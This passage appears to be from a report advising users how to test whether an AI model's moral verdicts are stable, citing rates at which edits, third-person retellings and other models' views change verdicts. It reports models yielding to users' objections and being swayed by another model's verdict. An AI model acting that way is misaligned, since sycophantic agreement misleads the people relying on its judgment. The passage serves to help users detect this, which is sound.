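Asking for reasons first takes no extra effort, and if the verdict differs from the one the model gives when it answers first, the user knows not to rely on either. The easiest way to hide an earlier answer from the model is to start a new conversation. The kidney study is the closest moral evidence for doing this, but it shows only that a new conversation can change a moral choice, not that it improves the choice.

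Asking for several independent answers is the best-supported check, and disagreement among them is a warning that the verdict may be unstable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated how likely an edit to a story was to change a model's verdict. The chance was between 35% and 55%, depending on the model, when verdicts on the original story had split about two to one over repeated runs, and between 15% and 25% when the runs had nearly all agreed. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, so a user could also ask about "the main person" instead of "me". The explanations became more assertive after this change, which suggests that a confident tone is a poor guide to whether a verdict is stable.

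A user can also collect answers from different models. Pairs of models in the same study agreed on 63% to 77% of verdicts. It is better to collect all the answers before showing any model another's, because reading another model's verdict first can sway a model's own, as happened in GPT-4.1's debates with Claude. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learn from much of the same text.

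A model can still give in to the user despite this. A user can check for this by raising an objection they know to be bad. If the model accepts it as readily as a good one, its agreement with the good one is weak evidence that the objection is sound. This check follows from the experiments, but it was not tested as a tool for users.

Rating the considerations first has the least evidence behind it, but it shows most directly when a verdict has changed how the considerations are rated. The user has to get the ratings before describing any of the case, because people's ratings shift while they are still reading. The user could ask in one conversation how serious a promise to help someone move is, and in another how urgently a person needs company after a break-up, and only then describe what Anna did. If the model called the promise serious and now calls it casual, the user can ask what changed.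 Users can also rate the considerations themselves before consulting a model. They should write these ratings down, because their memory of them can drift towards the verdict, as in the Quest case.
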